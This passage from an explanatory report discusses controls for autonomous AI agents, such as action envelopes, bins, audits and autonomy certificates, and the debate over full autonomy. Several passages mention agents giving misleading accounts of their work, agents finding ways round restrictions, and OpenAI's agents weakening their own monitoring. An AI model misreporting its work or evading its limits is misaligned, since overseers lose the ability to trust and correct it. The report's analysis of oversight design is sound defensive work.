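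Safin and Balta describe two ways of building such limits into the tools an agent uses. In *tool fencing*, the tool rejects any request outside its limits. For example, the tool that moves files could refuse every request involving the contracts folder. In *write staging*, the agent's change remains a draft until someone or something confirms it. The bin is a simple form of write staging.

Safin and Balta also describe how an agent's level of autonomy can change with experience. A public-sector organisation had an agent that sorted incoming documents and emailed each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email. As the system's accuracy improved, they dropped this step and sent an expert only the documents about which the system had low confidence. A department that received a misdirected document could also notice the mistake. This progression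 is sensible if low confidence is a good sign of error, but Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends writing these choices down as a policy that people can review and test. It also recommends that teams justify using an agent instead of something simpler. For example, a scheduled script that moves temporary files to the bin after 90 days might free enough space without AI.

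### Controls for an agent that nobody is watching

When the agent runs overnight, something else has to limit its mistakes and reveal them in time. Ghanem proposes an *action envelope*, a set of limits that an accountable person fixes in advance. Inside the envelope the agent works at full speed. Anything outside it waits for approval or is unavailable. An envelope for the shared drive could include:

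- **Permissions.** The agent can move files from ordinary folders to the bin, but it cannot empty the bin, send email or change its own access.
- **Quantity and spending.** It stops after 1,000 files or $20 of computing.
- **Time.** Its access to the drive expires at 6 am, even if the agent is still running.
- **Logs.** The drive records every move, so the record does not depend on the agent.
- **Audit.** Someone examines a sample within a week, while the bin still holds the files.

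With these limits, the company can estimate the most damage the agent could do in one night without knowing how often it makes mistakes. If restoring a file takes $2 of staff time, 1,000 wrong moves would cost $2,000, plus the disruption until someone restored the files. Without an audit, a month of such nights could put 30,000 files in the bin, and the earliest would start to disappear from it. The drive could prevent this by blocking new runs until someone had finished the previous week's audit.

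The auditor should compare the agent's summary of its work with the drive's log. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) recommend this because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done. They also suggest setting an agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a deleted file. If the agent returns a summary instead of reporting that the file is missing, the company has good reason to distrust its other reports.

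### What deployed agents offer

A company that buys an agent can set a different level of autonomy for each type of action only if the product allows it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It grades the agents' autonomy by the user's role, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level | Typical control |
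|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | The agent finishes a set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Some ask before logging in or paying |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs them, often 3 to 5 in use | The customer chooses the triggers and limits |

Some products already add oversight for sensitive actions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before steps such as paying for an order, and three command-line agents ask before operations such as editing files. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, does not ask for such approval once the user has started it.

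Settings can also undo a cautious default. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business build its own agents. Their actions require approval unless the business changes that setting. But an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer's record changes, can run in the background without approval.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others, including Breeze, even though those agents act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or to withdraw the misbehaving one from use. A manager who suspects one bad deletion may well hesitate to stop all of the company's agents.

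Only nine of the 30 agents had documentation showing that they run in an isolated environment, which limits what a faulty agent can reach. Twenty-three had no public information about testing by outsiders. Across all 30, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank.

An agent may have a control even if the entry for it is blank, because Staufer and colleagues worked from documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Products also change quickly. For example, automated checking has since become the default on several plans for Claude Code, which is in the Index. A buyer should therefore try each kind of action on a copy of the drive and record which ones the agent carries out without asking.

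### Autonomy earned by performance

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out principles for managing the risks of AI agents after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. On human oversight, they accept that nobody can approve every step of a long task, so they recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can combine approval with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and can loosen the requirements for an agent that proves reliable.

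A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems for giving an agent more autonomy. If an agent moves 3,000 files without error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. The company also knows only about the errors that someone has found. If the manager catches 13.6% of errors, 3,000 moves with no *known* errors are consistent with about 22 wrong ones. Planted errors and careful audits would give the company a much better basis for relaxing its rules.

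The record also applies only to similar work. Success with temporary files is poor evidence that an agent will handle contracts well, and a new model may behave differently from the one the company came to trust.

### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body, such as a government agency, a charity or a company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent with an *autonomy case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

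The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings. A developer that gave its agent a new tool for changing a database would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review. Many software companies update their products every few weeks, so frequent renewals would be expensive, but less frequent ones would leave certificates out of date.

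It is also hard to prove that an agent never exceeds a given level of autonomy. Testers can confirm that it asked for approval in 500 trials, but not that it will ask in an unusual case. The customer may also weaken the certificate by choosing "Always Allow".

A certificate would be more useful if it listed the highest level of autonomy for each kind of action. Even then, the level would not measure danger. Feng, McDonald and Zhang acknowledge that an agent that needs only a simple approval before a risky action may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

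*Assisted evaluations* could provide evidence of an agent's level by adding user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds. A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so a test with 100 tasks would take 500 attempts. Starting at the level the developer expects would reduce the work, as would having another AI system play the user.

The result depends partly on the helper. An agent that passes with an alert expert approving its actions might fail with a tired manager, and an AI system playing the user may not reproduce the manager's fatigue. The company could adapt the method by having its own staff supervise the agent on a copy of the drive, with a few harmful actions planted among the routine ones.

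### The dispute over full autonomy

Certificates and envelopes assume that some agents may run with nobody ready to intervene. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people should always keep some control. They examined product claims, industry surveys, news reports and research, and compared the benefits and risks of agents for 14 values. Greater autonomy could improve efficiency, for example, but increased the risks to privacy, safety and security. They found "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and prefer systems that leave people partly in control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

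One of their reasons is that actions that seem safe on their own can cause harm together. Another is that an agent with a person's access can delete files or spend money without setting off an alarm, because its actions look like the person's own.

Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker evidence that a manager approving a fiftieth deletion in one afternoon would catch a mistake. The people in 1980 had independent sources to compare and a single question of enormous importance to answer.

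People who favour more delegation can point to tasks that machines have done well alone. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, another DARPA contest, the rules forbade human help. Ghanem reports that the competing AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The contest took place under controlled conditions, and software can test whether a repair works, so the result supports full autonomy for tasks of that kind but not for deciding which contracts a company needs.

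Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest two situations in which full autonomy may be justified. The agent might work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world, or the material might be so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined give some support to the second case, since people tended to make results worse when the AI was better at the task than they were.

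Careful delegation can also be safer than requiring approval from someone who misses most of the harmful actions. Suppose ten of the drive agent's 10,000 deletions are harmful, and each costs the company $10,000 if it is permanent. If a manager reviews every deletion but catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the company loses $86,400 on average. Now suppose nobody reviews the deletions, but the files go to a bin that the agent cannot empty, and restoring one costs $50. If audits and complaints lead people to recover nine of the ten files, the company loses $10,450. The company loses less without the manager's review as long as people recover more than about 14% of the wrongly deleted files.

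This saving comes from the bin, not from the manager's absence. Using both approval and a bin would be safer than using either alone, but in this example the 10,000 extra reviews would cost $10,000 and prevent only about $1,400 of losses.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define full autonomy differently. Mitchell and colleagues mean an agent that can write and run its own code beyond the limits people have set. An overnight agent that can only move files to a bin would not qualify, even with nobody there to stop it. Ghanem allows full autonomy only for narrow tasks, such as removing duplicate security alerts, and wants people to decide what the system is for, answer for its results and be able to halt it.

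Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that the better training some people expect to make human oversight unnecessary depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that failures are unavoidable when a flexible system serves people whose needs conflict. For example, one department may want old drafts deleted while another relies on them, and no amount of training can settle which department the agent should favor.

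Disagreement about whether limits will hold is harder to settle. An agent that can write and run code may find a way round a restriction its developers thought was firm. In 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring after misreading routine instructions. The company can make this less likely by having the drive enforce the limits, under an account the agent cannot change, but the agent might still exploit a flaw in the drive's software. If the agent can run its own code, the company has good reason to keep the only copies of its contracts somewhere the agent cannot reach.
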